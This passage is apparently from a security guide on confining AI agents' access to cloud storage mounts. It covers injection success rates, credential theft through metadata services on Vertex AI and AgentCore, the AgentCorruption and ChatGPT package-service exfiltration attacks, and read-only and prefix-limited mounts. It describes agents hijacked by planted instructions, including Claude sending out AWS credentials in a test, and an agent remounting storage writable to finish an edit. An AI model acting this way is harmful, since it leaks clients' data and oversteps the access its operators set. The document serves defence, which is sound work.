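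The consultancy's obvious risk is the contract summary. If the agent can read the whole bucket and staff forward its summary to client 42, a planted instruction could make the agent include another client's prices. Limiting the agent to `client-042/` prevents that disclosure, whatever the network settings. But the agent could still put client 42's confidential terms in a summary that staff also send to the supplier who planted the instruction.

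### How often injections succeed

Anthropic and OpenAI publish success rates for attacks on their models, and these rates have fallen a good deal since the Cowork demonstration. The security company Gray Swan tests how well models resist prompt injection. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the test as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The results below come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a safety report released with a model), as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

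| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |

OpenAI reports its own tests, which are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% in August 2026 for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning those hidden in emails, files or tool responses. Attacks typed by a user succeeded about 0.05% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports an October score for the newer GPT-6 Sol that corresponds to a failure rate of 2.87%. The gap between direct and indirect attacks matters for agents that use storage mounts because they spend their time reading other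 people's files.

Results for the same model vary widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. Later results are better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's added safeguards. Without them, The Space Lab gives an attack success rate of 3.7%. Neither setting closely resembles an agent searching a directory of contracts with shell commands.

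In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attempts were far from independent, since independent attempts would have raised the second figure to 99%.

That dependence also makes large test sets less informative than they look. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model separately on successful attacks from each of two automated tools. Training on the larger set, with 7,132 attacks, produced a weaker defence than training on the smaller set, with 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the first model in 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second in 11. The researchers suspect that many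 of the attacks were rewordings of a few tricks. When they trained models with their own method, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

PromptArmor now runs a benchmark of attacks on business workflows, including data theft. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks against frontier models from every provider. The company sells protection against such attacks, but its Cowork demonstration is a good reason to take the claim seriously.

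The consultancy can use these rates in its loss estimate, though they measure success in test environments, not the chance of a real breach. Its invented 2% chance of a successful injection happens to match Opus 5's result within 15 attempts, so the expected loss stays at $15,000 for each planted document if the agent can read the whole bucket. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 20% rate, it would be $150,000. If an agent with that higher rate could read only client 42's files, the expected loss would be $750, one-twentieth of the loss with Opus 5 and the whole bucket.

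Resistance to planted text also gives little protection when the user supplies the harmful instruction. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague a plausible email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included routine set-up steps and an instruction to read the user's AWS credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

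## Vertex AI and Bedrock AgentCore: default identities that reach beyond the task

Keeping the credentials file out of an agent's reach protects only the credentials stored in it. An agent hosted on a cloud platform also runs under an identity there, and its code can usually request a temporary credential for that identity, regardless of what the operator has mounted.

Research published in 2026 showed how much access the default identities gave on two managed services for running agents, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.

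### How a hosted agent gets its credential

A program in the cloud needs a credential to call other cloud services. If developers copy a permanent key onto each machine, the key can leak and somebody has to replace it. Cloud providers therefore offer a metadata service, which answers web requests at a fixed address that only the machine can use. The operator assigns the machine an identity, which Google calls a service account and AWS calls a role. To read a bucket, the program's cloud library fetches a temporary credential for that identity from the metadata service and signs the request with it, so the developer never handles a key.

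The metadata service accepts requests based on the machine they come from, so it cannot distinguish the agent's own program from a command that the model wrote after reading a malicious invoice. AgentCore runs agents in microVMs (small virtual machines), and AWS warns that any code or person inside one can obtain the credential of the execution role, the identity the agent runs under. This is true in every network mode, so cutting the agent off from the internet does not block access to the credential.

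Unix permissions don't help inside the microVM either. AWS notes that AgentCore's persistent file systems store file permissions but don't enforce them within a session, because the agent is the machine's only user. This also means an operator can't run the mount software and the model's commands as separate users and let only the mount software contact the metadata service, as they could on an ordinary server.

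Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* points out that a role's credential, once outside the sandbox, also works for AWS services that the sandbox could not contact because of its network limits.

### Vertex AI: read access to every bucket

In *Double Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI where customers deploy agents (The Hacker News, March 2026). By default, an agent ran as a "service agent", an account that Google manages so that its services can use a customer's resources. This account had access across the customer's whole project, Google's term for a container of cloud resources.

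The researchers built an agent with Google's development kit and gave it a tool that requests the service agent's credential and returns it. They deployed the agent in a controlled environment, and every call to it returned the credential. Because they did not use prompt injection or otherwise trick an ordinary agent, their study shows what the default credential permitted but not how often an attacker could get such an agent to reveal one.

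An attacker might obtain the credential in two ways. Unit 42 worries about developers who download a ready-made agent with a tool of this kind hidden in it. A prompt injection could also make a legitimate agent request the credential, if it had a shell or another tool that could query the metadata service.

The researchers could use the credential to read the data in every storage bucket in the project. Unit 42 lists four storage permissions that allowed this access.

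| Permission | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| `storage.buckets.list` | Listing the project's buckets |
| `storage.buckets.get` | Reading a bucket's settings |
| `storage.objects.list` | Listing the objects in a bucket |
| `storage.objects.get` | Reading an object |

All four permissions are read-only, so an auditor looking for agents that could alter or delete files would have found nothing wrong with this account's storage access. Yet the permissions are enough to find and copy every document in the project. Read-only permission protects files from damage, but their confidentiality depends on how many files the permission covers, and here it covered more than the widest mount discussed so far. If the consultancy kept its payroll records and backups in other buckets of the same project, the contract agent could have read those too.

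The same credential worked on some of Google's own systems. The researchers used it to download restricted software images that form the core of the agent service and to read deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent. One of those files named another restricted bucket, which the credential could not open. Google told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the service agent from changing production images.

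Unit 42 also found that the credential's OAuth scopes, which limit the Google services a token may be used with, included Gmail, Calendar and Drive. To open anyone's mail or documents, the account would have needed a separate permission, which it did not have by default. But customers could not edit the scopes, so if an administrator later granted that permission for some other reason, the scopes would not stop the agent from using it.

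### Google's reply and the present default

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also advised customers to bring their own service account, which means creating one for the agent with only the permissions it needs and using it instead of the default. This works, but customers have to learn that the default account is too broad and then restrict the permissions themselves. According to Unit 42, Google has also changed the deployment process, so the published code may no longer run as written. That change does not by itself reduce an account's permissions.

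Google now offers an identity with much narrower default access. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes an identity that belongs to a single agent and is backed by a certificate that Google issues and manages. By default, the agent can access models and its own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes. The listed defaults do not include the customer's storage buckets.

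The new identity protects only the agents that use it. Agents deployed under the old service agent keep that account's permissions. The consultancy can check which identity an agent runs under in Google's console and then review the roles attached to it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* recommends custom roles, in which an administrator picks each permission. The administrator must also choose where to grant the role, because even four carefully chosen read permissions would recreate the problem that Unit 42 found if they were granted on the whole project.

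### AgentCorruption: from one agent to the others

Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, presented an attack it named AgentCorruption on 8 October 2026 at SecTor, a security conference in Toronto. According to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026), the researchers started with a publicly accessible agent, such as a customer-support chatbot, that had an ordinary tool for making web requests. One malicious prompt made the agent use that tool to query the metadata service and hand over its temporary credential.

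The credential's default role gave access to AgentCore resources throughout the customer's account in one AWS region. The researchers could use it to list and invoke the customer's other agents, read their active sessions, download their source code, and obtain keys from AWS's password store and the agents' settings. In one demonstration, they edited an agent's long-term memory so that the agent would keep forwarding new conversations to them after they had lost their original access.

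Spcnet.it's headline mentions every agent in a region, but the attack stayed within a single customer's account. Spcnet.it found no reports of the attack being used outside research. In Zenity's scenario, the attacker writes to the agent directly, whereas the consultancy's attacker has to plant instructions in a document and hope the model follows them. Once the model follows the instructions, the later steps don't depend on how they arrived.

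Zenity reported the problem on 25 December 2025. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, Amazon had moved AgentCore entirely to version 2 of the metadata service by February 2026 but did not remove the excessive permissions until September. The default role can no longer invoke other agents, read their private conversations or open the password store indiscriminately.

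Version 2 makes a caller first obtain a session token, using a type of web request that simple page-fetching tools usually can't send, so it should block the route that Zenity used. It does little to stop an agent with a shell, which can send any type of request. Agents that work on mounted files generally have a shell, so the reduced permissions matter more for them. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* documents a setting that makes an agent's machine refuse version 1 requests. Operators can check that setting, and they should also check the role, because a role created from the old default probably keeps its old permissions until an administrator edits it.

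AgentCorruption also shows that an agent can reach files through other agents. Suppose the consultancy runs a chatbot on its website with no permission to read the bucket, and an internal contract agent that can read all of it. Under the old default role, a stranger who hijacked the chatbot could have used its credential to invoke the contract agent and ask it for documents. The chatbot's own storage permissions would have looked safe in a review, so an operator also has to count the files that an agent can get other agents to read.

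Unit 42 found a similar weakness in AgentCore's starter toolkit, which sets up an agent and its permissions automatically. The roles it created applied broadly across the AWS account instead of to particular resources, so one agent could compromise every other AgentCore agent in the account. In its security guidance, AWS advises customers not to use in production the policies that its command-line tool generates. It is better to make the first policy narrow, because developers may not replace one that causes no errors once their agent works.

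### Why a stolen credential is worse than a stolen file

Getting the consultancy's 6 GB of files out of a sandbox takes time and a high-bandwidth channel. A temporary credential fits on a page, so a hijacked agent could put it in a web address, a chat reply or a comment on a bug report. Even a very slow channel, such as the download counts that could leak data from Claude Code, might carry a credential eventually.

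The attacker can then use the credential on their own machine. The storage service receives correctly signed requests and sends the files straight to the attacker, bypassing the sandbox's network. An egress allowlist therefore cannot block the downloads, and a limit on the size of the agent's output doesn't apply to them. Stopping the agent doesn't stop the downloads either, because the credential works until it expires or an administrator revokes its permissions.

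Even a credential that expires after an hour can give an attacker enough time to copy all 30,000 files. That requires fetching about eight files, or 1.7 MB, a second, which an ordinary home connection can manage. An attacker who still controls the agent can also have it request a new credential.

Suppose the consultancy mounts only `client-042/`, read-only, on a machine whose identity can read the whole bucket. With the invented figures used earlier, the expected loss for each planted document is $15,000, the figure for the whole bucket. That may be too low, because a credential is small and so easier to smuggle out than a file. If this raised the chance that an attacker could get it out from 25% to 50%, the expected loss would be $30,000.

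Criminals already collect credentials in bulk. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon observed in October and November 2026. The attackers' agents extracted keys from exposed AI applications, tested them, and graded each by what it gave access to. Most of the keys were for paid access to AI models, and Amazon stressed that not every target in the attackers' records was breached. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* adds that the agents also tried to reach cloud metadata services through flaws in web applications.

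### A dedicated identity

The most direct remedy is to give each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its work requires. For the contract task, the identity could read objects under `client-042/` but could not access other buckets or invoke other agents. Someone who stole its credential could read 150 files.

According to AWS, an AgentCore execution role applies to everything the agent does, and the operator can't narrow it for a single invocation in the agent's configuration. An agent that handles all 200 clients therefore needs a role that covers all 200 prefixes, unless the consultancy deploys a separate copy for each client or issues a short-lived, scoped credential for each task. AWS suggests that the agent can request the scoped credential itself, but a hijacked agent could ignore it and fetch the role's broader one from the metadata service. It is safer for a program outside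 the agent's machine to request the scoped credential.

AWS also promotes a design in which an agent acts with the permissions of the employee using it. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an example with sales and finance staff. Each request includes the employee's department, and the database blocks other departments' records, whatever the agent requests. The design is weaker in AWS's document-search service, where the department filter runs in the application, and AWS recommends separate document collections for customers who need strict isolation.

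An employee's permissions are a sensible upper limit for an agent, but they can be far broader than a task requires. If a partner at the consultancy may open every client's folder, an agent with the partner's permissions can read all 30,000 files even when its task is to summarise 20. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, wrote in November that an agent should have at most its employee's permissions, and he expects many jobs to call for less, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

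Soon afterwards, at its re:Invent conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which assigns a verifiable identity to every agent and sub-agent, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). With separate identities, customers can write a narrow rule for each agent and trace a request to the agent that made it, but somebody still has to write the rules. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers should also be able to test a provider's controls independently when the same company supplies the infrastructure and the agent service. Outside researchers found the defaults on both Vertex AI and AgentCore, which supports her point.

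### Blocking the credential service

The security company BeyondTrust recommends attaching no execution role where code doesn't need AWS, so that the agent's machine never receives a credential that could be stolen. The advice follows two flaws in AgentCore's Python software, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reported in September 2026. A software package's name could contain a hidden command, and BeyondTrust used one to read the role's credential. AWS's first fix replaced a list of banned characters with a stricter rule, but BeyondTrust got past that too. The attack worked only if an outsider could influence the package name and the operator had attached a role to the sandbox. The isolation around the microVM held throughout, but it did not protect the credential inside.

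The consultancy's agent needs files from AWS, so its operator would have to separate the program that fetches them from the shell where the model runs commands. One machine could hold the role and supply the 150 files, while the shell runs on another machine with no role. Keeping a mount's credential outside the sandbox creates the same separation. On virtual machines that it manages itself, the consultancy could instead switch off the metadata service or use a firewall to block the agent's user from contacting it. Either measure breaks programs that need the service but can no longer reach it, including mount software.

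AWS recommends a separate service, AgentCore Identity, to manage the keys and tokens that agents use for third-party products such as Slack and GitHub, so that they don't appear in the agent's code or logs. Using it would have left less for Zenity to find in other agents' settings, although the execution role's own credential is still available on the machine.

### Conditions on where a credential works

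An administrator can also tie a credential to a network so that it doesn't work elsewhere if stolen. On AWS, a rule in the role's policy can use the condition `aws:SourceVpc` to deny every storage request from outside the company's private network. S3 then refuses requests from the attacker's computer, even though their signatures are valid.

The condition has to be on the role or the bucket, because an endpoint policy doesn't affect a thief on the public internet who isn't using the company's endpoint. The role is usually easier, since a rule on the bucket applies to everyone who uses it and could block staff who work from home or an AWS service that reads the bucket on the company's behalf.

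Cloudflare investigated a case in which attackers obtained an account-level token with no network address restrictions or rate limit. The Columbus Post reports about 400 requests for database copies within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any of them returned data. Restricting the token to approved network addresses would have stopped the attackers from using it on their own machines.

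The remedies protect different numbers of files in the consultancy's bucket. The last row assumes that the mount software runs on another machine.

| Change | A hijacked agent can read | A thief elsewhere can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30,000 files | 30,000 files |
| Identity limited to `client-042/` | 150 files | 150 files |
| Network condition on the role | 30,000 files | None |
| No access to the credential service | 150 files | None, with no credential to steal |

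If the network condition is the only control, a hijacked agent can still read everything from inside the network, but it has to send the files out through the sandbox, where an allowlist or a size limit might stop it. Adding a narrow identity takes little work and keeps a mistake in one rule from exposing the whole bucket.

Where an operator can't set such a condition, logs may reveal the theft. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* ignores the calls an AgentCore role normally makes, to models, monitoring and AgentCore itself, and flags others. It should flag the copying of a bucket if the operator has turned on object-level logging. But it would also flag the contract agent's legitimate reads unless the consultancy wrote an exception for them. The rule might miss a thief who used the credential to invoke other agents, as Zenity's researchers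 did, because it ignores calls to AgentCore. BeyondTrust likewise warns that such activity can look like the application's normal work.

A network condition works only if the agent's requests come from a network the company can identify. If the company rents sandboxes from another provider, storage requests may come from addresses shared with the provider's other customers. A rule that allows those addresses would also allow requests from an attacker who rented a sandbox there.

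## LangSmith and Tensorlake sandboxes: what a read-only mount stops

LangSmith, a platform for building and running AI agents, keeps the AWS key for an S3 bucket out of the agent's sandbox. Programs in the sandbox send their storage requests to a signing proxy outside it, which checks and signs them. A hijacked agent therefore can't steal the key, but it can still use it through the proxy, which signs requests from any program in the sandbox.

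LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, warns customers that a read-only mount blocks file writes, but a program can still write to S3 by sending requests directly to it if the AWS role behind the proxy permits them.

### Two ways to change one contract

Suppose the consultancy mounts `client-042/` read-only in a LangSmith sandbox. It gives the proxy a role that another program already uses to upload reports, and that role can read and write the whole bucket. A planted instruction tells the agent to change the notice period in `contract.txt` from 90 days to 30. The agent first tries an ordinary edit.

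1. A shell command opens the file for writing.
2. The mount is read-only, so the open call fails, on Linux usually with the message "Read-only file system". S3 never receives a request.

The agent then writes a short Python script that uses AWS's software library.

1. The script uploads an altered copy of the contract to the key `client-042/contract.txt`, without using the mounted directory.
2. The proxy signs the request with a temporary credential for the role.
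3. S3 checks the role's policy, finds that the role may write to that key, and replaces the object.
4. The next program that opens the contract through the read-only mount gets the altered text, once any cached copy has expired.

The script could overwrite any of the bucket's 30,000 files just as easily, because LangSmith doesn't confine a shared role to the mounted prefixes.

LangChain tells customers to enforce read-only access in the role's own policy, and LangSmith generates a sample policy from the mount settings. The sample permits listing and reading under the prefix, plus writing and deleting if the mount is writable. If the operator leaves the prefix blank, it covers every object in the bucket. The operator has to attach the policy manually. LangSmith can instead narrow the role to the mounts' own limits whenever it obtains a temporary credential. For S3 Files, AWS supplies a ready-made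 read-only policy, which *Troubleshooting S3 Files* lists among the policies that let a machine mount a file system.

LangChain's set-up instructions end with a check that code in the sandbox can read the mounted files and write to any writable mount. The consultancy's sandbox would pass this check. A better test would also include a direct upload to `client-042/` and pass only if the upload returned an error.

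### Tensorlake's three layers

Tensorlake, another sandbox provider, mounts file systems that it hosts itself, so it controls both the sandbox and the storage. Tensorlake describes three layers of enforcement behind a read-only mount:

- The mount inside the sandbox is read-only, so file writes fail.
- A proxy on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox, filters out writes.
- The storage credential that Tensorlake issues for the mount carries no permission to write.

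If one layer fails, another can still block the write. A hijacked agent running as root might remount the directory as writable, but the proxy would still drop its writes. If a flaw in the proxy let a write through, the storage service would reject it because the credential doesn't permit writing. The consultancy's LangSmith sandbox had only the first of these layers.

Tensorlake also won't place a sandbox with a read-only mount on machines that can't enforce the limit, so the sandbox sometimes won't start. Engineers call this failing closed. By contrast, older machines silently skip prefetching, which downloads a file system in the background. The difference makes sense because skipping prefetching makes the agent run more slowly, whereas nobody might notice a missing read-only limit until a program had overwritten something. E2B, a third provider, doesn't offer read-only mounts for its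 storage volumes, so an operator who moves an agent there has to protect the originals in some other way.

None of Tensorlake's three layers limits reading. Every user in the sandbox can reach every mount, and ordinary file permissions determine which files they can open.

### What Mountpoint allows by default

Mountpoint allows some writes by default. AWS's *Mountpoint for Amazon S3*, the 2023 general release announcement, explains that programs can create new files through a mount, but that deleting files requires an extra option. Scality's *Mountpoint for Amazon S3 File System Behavior*, which documents a storage product built on Mountpoint, adds that replacing a file requires a different option.

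| Operation through the mount | Default | Option that changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a file | Allowed | None |
| Create a new file | Allowed | `--read-only` blocks it |
| Replace an existing file | Refused | `--allow-overwrite` permits it |
| Delete a file | Refused | `--allow-delete` permits it |
| Rename a file | Not supported | None |

With these defaults, a hijacked agent can't edit `contract.txt` through the mount, but it can create `contract-amended.txt` beside it. A colleague, or the next agent, may well mistake the new file for the latest version. Mounting the source files read-only prevents this.

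The defaults are also easy to undo from inside the machine. An error message in Mountpoint's source code, in Docs.rs' *mountpoint-s3-fs 0.9.3*, includes instructions to remount with `--allow-overwrite`. An agent that can run Mountpoint and use its credential might follow them to finish an edit its user had asked for, even with no attacker involved.

For each arrangement, the route of a write determines whether it succeeds.

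| Arrangement | File write through the mount | Write request sent directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangSmith read-only mount, role that allows writes | Refused | Accepted |
| LangSmith read-only mount, role limited to reads | Refused | Refused |
| Tensorlake read-only mount | Refused | Refused |
| Mountpoint defaults, usable credential that allows writes | New files only | Accepted |

### What blocking writes prevents

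If the credential doesn't permit writing, a hijacked agent can't delete or alter the consultancy's files. Altering them is probably more dangerous than deleting them. Staff are likely to spot a missing contract, but a notice period changed to 30 days looks normal, and the agent would copy it into the summary.

The agent also can't plant instructions in the files for later agents, as a hijacked session could in a shared S3 Files directory. This protection matters most for instructions and skills that many agents share. LangSmith keeps these in a store called Context Hub and always mounts them read-only. An agent can change its own copy, but the next refresh overwrites the change. LangSmith never sends the change back to the store, so later sessions get the operator's text.

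Blocking writes can also prevent theft when the attacker collects the data from a store that the agent can write to. The store doesn't have to hold documents. In September 2026, the security company Check Point reported that ChatGPT had leaked data between accounts through a service for installing software.

### The ChatGPT package service

ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers that have no direct internet access and cannot contact other accounts' containers. OpenAI let them install software packages from an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory, which can attach short named notes called properties to the files it stores. According to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credential that containers used for downloads also let them write properties. A container from one account could add a property to a package, and a container from another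 account could read it.

Check Point's researchers used these notes to read a victim's email.

1. The attacker got an instruction into the victim's ChatGPT session through a shared conversation, a prompt that the victim pasted in, or a custom version of ChatGPT. It told the agent to look for tasks in the package service.
2. From their own account, the attacker wrote a task into a property.
3. The victim asked an ordinary question. While answering it, ChatGPT also fetched the task and read messages from the Gmail account that the victim had connected.
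4. ChatGPT wrote the messages into properties, and the attacker's container read them there. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the researchers split data too large for one property into chunks and reassembled it at the other end.

The victim saw a normal answer. The only visible trace was a small "Talked to Gmail" label that appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026). OpenAI has shut down the package service involved. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* notes that the channel had already closed when Check Point finished its report.

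The containers needed only to download packages, but their credential also permitted writing. With a read-only credential, the researchers could not have used the package service to issue tasks or collect the results. The consultancy's LangSmith sandbox has a similar fault, because a source that looks read-only is accessed with a credential that also permits writing. An egress allowlist would not have helped, since the containers were supposed to contact the package service.

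Read-only access to Gmail would not have helped either, because ChatGPT only read the mail. The missing limit was on a service other than Gmail. An operator who mounts `client-042/` read-only therefore has to find everywhere else the agent can write, such as a package cache, a log store or a ticket system, and check who can read each one.

### Reading and sending still work

An agent with a read-only mount can still read every file in it and send the contents out by another route, as Claude did in the Cowork attack. On Vertex AI, read permissions alone were enough to copy every bucket in a project. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden connection from ChatGPT's code containers to the public internet, which a ban on storage writes would not have closed.

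In the loss estimate, blocking writes can reduce only the chance that data has a way out, for which the invented figure was 25%. Suppose that in one-fifth of those cases the only way out is a store the agent can write to. Blocking writes then lowers the chance to 20% and, if the agent can read the whole bucket, lowers the expected loss per planted document from $15,000 to $12,000. Limiting the agent to client 42's files lowers it to $75. But the estimate counts only stolen data, so it leaves out the main benefit of read-only access, keeping the originals intact.

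### Read-only sources and one output prefix

Most agents have to save something, so operators usually mount the source files read-only and provide a separate place for results. The documentation for ms-enclave, a library that runs agents' code in containers, recommends mounting inputs read-only to prevent accidental writes and collecting results in a fixed output directory.

For the contract task, the consultancy could set up two mounts and give the credential matching permissions.

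| Prefix | Mount | Credential permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `client-042/` | Read-only | Listing and reading |
| `agent-output/task-0817/` | Writable | Writing |

The output prefix lies outside `client-042/` so that the client's next agent doesn't read an earlier agent's output as a source document. A hijacked agent can still read 150 files but can no longer change them. It can also copy all 150 into the output prefix, along with any other text.

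The danger of that copy depends on who can read the prefix. If only the partner who requested the summary can open it, the agent has copied client 42's files to someone already allowed to read them. But if the consultancy publishes its agents' output on a portal for clients and their suppliers, the supplier who planted the instruction can download the files.

If all 200 clients shared one output prefix that every agent could read, an agent working for client 43 could find client 42's contracts there, along with any instructions a hijacked agent had left. Giving each task its own output prefix prevents this if the credential enforces the separation. The credential in the table allows writing to the output prefix but not reading from it. The agent can keep its drafts on the sandbox's own disk and upload the finished summary directly, which should work even if the mount software requires permission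 to list or read.

When several sandboxes mount the same Tensorlake file system, each one's writes become visible to the others as Tensorlake saves them. An agent can instead work in a private workspace and then publish the result to a shared branch, which is called promotion. According to Tensorlake, read-only mounts that follow the branch then pick up the new files automatically. Any human review therefore has to happen before promotion, because afterwards other agents may already have read the files. Tensorlake records who published each promotion, which helps to trace a planted instruction but doesn't prevent one.

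LangSmith gives all of a sandbox's Google Cloud Storage mounts the same access scope and rejects a configuration that mixes read-only and writable ones. LangChain suggests making every mount writable or using separate sandboxes. Making every mount writable is easier, but then only the permissions of the Google account behind the mounts protect the source files.

An operator can also do without a writable mount. The agent saves its summary on the sandbox's disk, and a program outside the sandbox collects the file and stores it. That program can enforce rules that a mount doesn't, such as a maximum size. A summary of 20 contracts should be far smaller than 1 MB, so a 1 MB limit would allow it but block a copy of client 42's 30 MB of files. The limit would still let through five average-sized files or a page of prices.

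### What the agent gives up

Many tools write to the same directory as the file they are working on. The command `sed -i`, a common way to edit text from a shell, creates a temporary file there and then renames it over the original. Office programs such as LibreOffice put a lock file beside an open document to warn other users. On a read-only mount, `sed -i` fails, and the office program usually opens the document for viewing only.

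Many of the same tools also fail on a writable bucket mount, so comparing a read-only bucket mount with an ordinary local disk exaggerates how much the read-only restriction breaks. AWS's *Mount an Amazon S3 bucket as a local file system* states that Mountpoint cannot modify existing files and does not support file locking. lakeFS, which adds version control to object storage, doesn't support renames, temporary files or file locks on its writable mounts. E2B warns that file locking on its volumes can hang, which is a particular problem for SQLite databases. S3 Files supports renaming, but according to AWS it has to write a new object and delete the old one.

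The usual remedy is to copy files to the sandbox's disk and edit the copies. Client 42's 20 task files total about 4 MB, so copying them takes little time or space. But the agent then has to keep track of which version is current, which is some of the trouble that mounts were meant to remove. The contract summary doesn't require editable copies, because the agent only reads the 20 files and writes one new one.

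A read-only mount creates much more work when the task is to change the originals. If the consultancy asks an agent to correct client 42's name in all 150 files, the agent can only produce 150 corrected copies, which somebody has to check and put in place. On lakeFS, changes made through a writable mount go to a temporary branch, a separate line of versions, so a reviewer could compare them with the originals before merging. This is more convenient than sorting through copies, but it protects the originals only if the agent's credential doesn't also allow it to merge.

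### Fixed snapshots and old versions

A read-only mount prevents the agent using it from changing the files, but other people and programs can still change them during the task. Tensorlake offers following mounts, which show the latest state of a file system, and pinned mounts, which show a single permanent snapshot. It recommends following mounts for shared skills, prompts and documents, where an operator wants agents to receive updates, but these mounts would also deliver a malicious update. On LangSmith, new material in Context Hub normally reaches running sandboxes within about 30 seconds, unless the operator loads it only once at the start.

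With a pinned snapshot, the consultancy's agent would have the same 150 files throughout the task, and a reviewer could later repeat the task on those files. Tensorlake requires pinned mounts to be read-only and won't delete a snapshot while a sandbox is using it. But if the snapshot contains the malicious invoice, deleting the invoice from the live file system doesn't remove it from the pinned mount. The operator has to create a clean snapshot and restart the agent with it.

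If an agent must have write access, object versioning limits the damage. S3 can keep earlier versions of an object when a program replaces or deletes it, so the consultancy could restore the contract with its 90-day notice period. This works only if the agent's credential doesn't permit deleting old versions and somebody notices the change. Until then, staff and other agents will rely on the false figure.

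Versioning also keeps text that people have deliberately removed. If the consultancy deleted a client's bank details from a contract last year, the earlier version still contains them. S3 has a separate permission for reading old versions, and an agent that summarises current files can usually do without it. The agent in the contract task has to describe how the terms changed, so it may need that permission if the consultancy overwrote the previous file with each amendment.

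## Cloudflare and Vercel sandboxes: limiting an agent to one prefix

A read-only agent still needs a limit on which files it can read. Sandbox providers offer a prefix option for mounts. Cloudflare's *Mount buckets* explains that, with a prefix set, only the contents under it are visible at the mount point. As with Mountpoint, the option does not restrict what the credential behind the mount can access.

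*Amazon S3*, a page in the documentation for the agent framework Mastra, warns that a prefix "isn't an authorization boundary". The prefix only limits which keys the file system requests. The page tells developers who need isolation to use a credential whose own policy covers only that prefix, and to keep any broader credential on their own servers.

Some mounts don't limit which files are visible. Cloudflare notes that most FUSE programs have to mount the whole bucket, and the customer's code then opens the path it needs.

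### Where Cloudflare stores the credential

A Cloudflare sandbox is a container controlled by the customer's Worker, a small program that runs on Cloudflare's network. Suppose the consultancy mounts its S3 bucket in such a sandbox with the prefix `/client-042/` and supplies an AWS key that can read the whole bucket. The mount software, s3fs, writes that key to a password file on the container's disk.

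A hijacked agent that lists the mounted directory finds 150 files. If it also reads the password file, it can use the key in a short script to request `client-043/contract.txt` from S3, which will return the file because the key permits access to it. Cloudflare warns that a compromised process can copy the key out of the container or use it on storage outside the intended scope.

Passing the key more carefully doesn't solve this. Vercel, a hosting company that also rents out sandboxes, gives two examples in *Mount remote storage*. In the simpler one, the operator gives the AWS credential only to the command that starts Mountpoint, but Vercel warns that any process in the sandbox can still read it while the mount is running.

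Cloudflare can keep the real credential out of the container with either a credential proxy or a bucket binding. A binding is an entry in the Worker's configuration that gives the Worker access to one R2 bucket without a key.

| Type of mount | What the container holds | How requests reach storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage address and key | The real key, in a file | s3fs signs them |
| The same, with credential proxy | A dummy key | Cloudflare signs them again outside the container |
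| R2 binding | No key | Cloudflare intercepts them outside the container |

The credential proxy is off by default so that existing programs keep working, but Cloudflare recommends it for every mount that uses a storage address and plans to make it the default. According to Cloudflare's *Storage*, a mount covers the entire bucket and allows writes unless the operator sets a prefix and the read-only option.

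### Signing is not checking

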